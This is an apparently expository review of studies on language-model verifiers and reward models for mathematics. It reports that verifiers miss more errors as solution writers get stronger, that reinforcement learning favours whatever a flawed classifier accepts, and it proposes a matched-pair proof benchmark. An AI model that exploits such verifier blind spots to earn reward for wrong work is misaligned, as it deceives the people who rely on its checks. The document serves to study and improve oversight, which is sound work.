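Even a classifier that checks the mathematics may fail when the writer improves, because the remaining errors could be harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) tested this with 15 language models as both writers and verifiers. Their mathematical tests used 2,347 problems with known answers, from school word problems to olympiad questions. The verifiers had no special training and did not see the reference answers. They wrote a check of each solution and then gave a verdict.

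Stronger models fail mostly on harder problems, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured error detection only on problems that every writer got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. They randomly chose one wrong solution per writer for each problem and repeated the choice eight times.

On the same problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed a similar decline. They became slightly better at recognising correct solutions as the writers improved, but this gain was far too small to compensate.

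Suppose the weaker writer is right 20% of the time and the stronger one 70%, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both.

| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 20% | 70% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 32% | 83% |
| *J* | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 43% | 73% |

Precision rises because the stronger writer makes fewer mistakes, so a developer who tracked only precision would see an improvement. But *J* falls by four-fifths, as does the average signal that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. In a training run, learning would slow once the policy became good, and the classifier would reward almost all of the remaining errors.

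Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the wrong solutions. Weak writers contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or fail to give an answer, while strong writers tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions and found fewer surface errors in those by stronger writers. Its counts may be wrong, but they fit the paper's examples.

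On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct one. GPT-4o made such a mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems. A policy trained with these verifiers would therefore get no reward for some of its rare correct solutions to hard problems.

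Using a more capable verifier did not reliably help. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, but on hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% to 70%. Two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict caught more errors on easy problems, but they too missed strong writers' errors more often.

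### How far the decline applies to proof training

The fall from 68% to 17% comes from one pair of writers and one verifier, and the second writer belongs to the same model family as the verifier. Related models may make the same mistakes, which would exaggerate the effect of writer strength, but the pattern also appears across other families, so this can't be the whole explanation. Faulty reference answers could also exaggerate the effect. If the reference is wrong, a strong writer's correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have failed.

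These were also final-answer problems, and the verifiers had not been trained for the task. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found a similar pattern in trained judges. Most judges trained on current models' responses had difficulty with those of newer models, while older models' responses caused fewer problems.

Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by GPT-OSS of two very hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven, all of which had a critical error. Neither taking a majority of five verdicts nor providing a reference solution solved the problem. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so a judge can wrongly accept proofs even when the writer is weaker. Some of these proofs came from methods that generate many attempts and keep the ones a judge rates highest. Reinforcement learning applies a similar pressure, since it favours whatever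 the classifier accepts.

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of a single policy improving, because the models also differ in style and training. Gupta and Joshi cite two results from training runs. In one, a step-level reward model lost accuracy as the policy changed. In the other, from medicine, the share of wrong decisions among newly credited rubric items grew from 39% to 65% under a weak judge, but there was no such trend under a strong judge. Neither run used a verdict on a whole proof as the reward.

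### Training on easy problems and judging hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide the most optimistic evidence in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models only on the three easier levels of the MATH dataset and used them on the two harder levels. They hoped that the ability to judge solutions would transfer to hard problems better than the ability to solve them, so that people would need to label only the easy problems.

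Weighting votes among sampled solutions by the reward models' scores gave more accurate answers than a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter writer. Picking the solution with the highest reward worked less well than weighted voting, possibly because it favours solutions that were mistakenly given too high a reward.

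The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller. The table shows accuracy on the hard test problems for 7-billion-parameter policies that started from two different sets of training data.

| Training | First data set (PRM800K) | Second data set (MetaMath) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, final-answer rewards | 14.1% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 14.9% | 16.0% |
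| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | not reported | 10.7% |

Under PPO, adding the hard problems and the reward model raised accuracy by 0.8 and 0.7 points, or about two more problems solved in each case. Under DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, adding the hard problems reduced accuracy from 16.0% to 10.7%, below its starting level. There is therefore only weak evidence that a policy can learn to solve hard problems from the reward model, even though the reward model was useful for selection.

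Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues because the two studies varied different things. Sun and colleagues made the problems harder but used proof writers that were weak by current standards. Zhou and colleagues also found that difficulty alone did little to hide errors. Errors escaped detection when the writers were stronger, and training is designed to make a policy a stronger writer.

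Later results on new problems are mixed. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* found that each judge tested did somewhat worse on questions it wasn't trained on. The precision of Mahdavi and colleagues' classifier rose when it was moved from an easier corpus to harder contest proofs by stronger models, but the untrained model's precision also rose when the prompt was stricter.

### Matched pairs

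A better test would use pairs of proofs of the same theorem, identical except for one step that is sound in one version and false in the other. Topic, author, length and formatting would then be the same within each pair, so a classifier could tell the proofs apart only by the mathematics. The pairs would cover many topics and writers in equal numbers, so that a classifier could not do well by checking only algebra or only one model's proofs.

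A pair would count as solved only if the classifier accepted the sound version and rejected the false one. A classifier that relied on topic or author would give both versions the same verdict and solve none. Random guessing would solve at most 25% of pairs. The embedding network's 75% on the Open Proof Corpus did not require telling a sound version from a false one.

Changing a step to create the flawed proof in each pair can leave traces, such as a later line that no longer follows, and a classifier might pick up that inconsistency without detecting the original error. Editors could avoid this by choosing errors that leave the later text intact, such as omitting a necessary case or dropping a condition of a theorem. They should also make a harmless edit to the sound proof, so that signs of editing do not reveal the label. Experts would need to confirm that the sound proof is valid and that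 the changed step invalidates the flawed one.

Mahdavi and colleagues' final-answer set balances right and wrong solutions for each problem, but the two kinds can still differ in length, style and method. FormalRewardBench includes pairs that differ in a single detail, though its proofs are in Lean.

The same test could measure the effect of stronger proof writers. A developer would build one set of pairs from an early checkpoint's proofs and another from a late checkpoint's. Both sets would use the same problems and, where possible, errors that each checkpoint made. If the classifier solved 70% of the early pairs and 40% of the late ones, the decline could not come from a change in topic or a higher share of correct proofs. With 200 pairs in each set, a drop of that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance.
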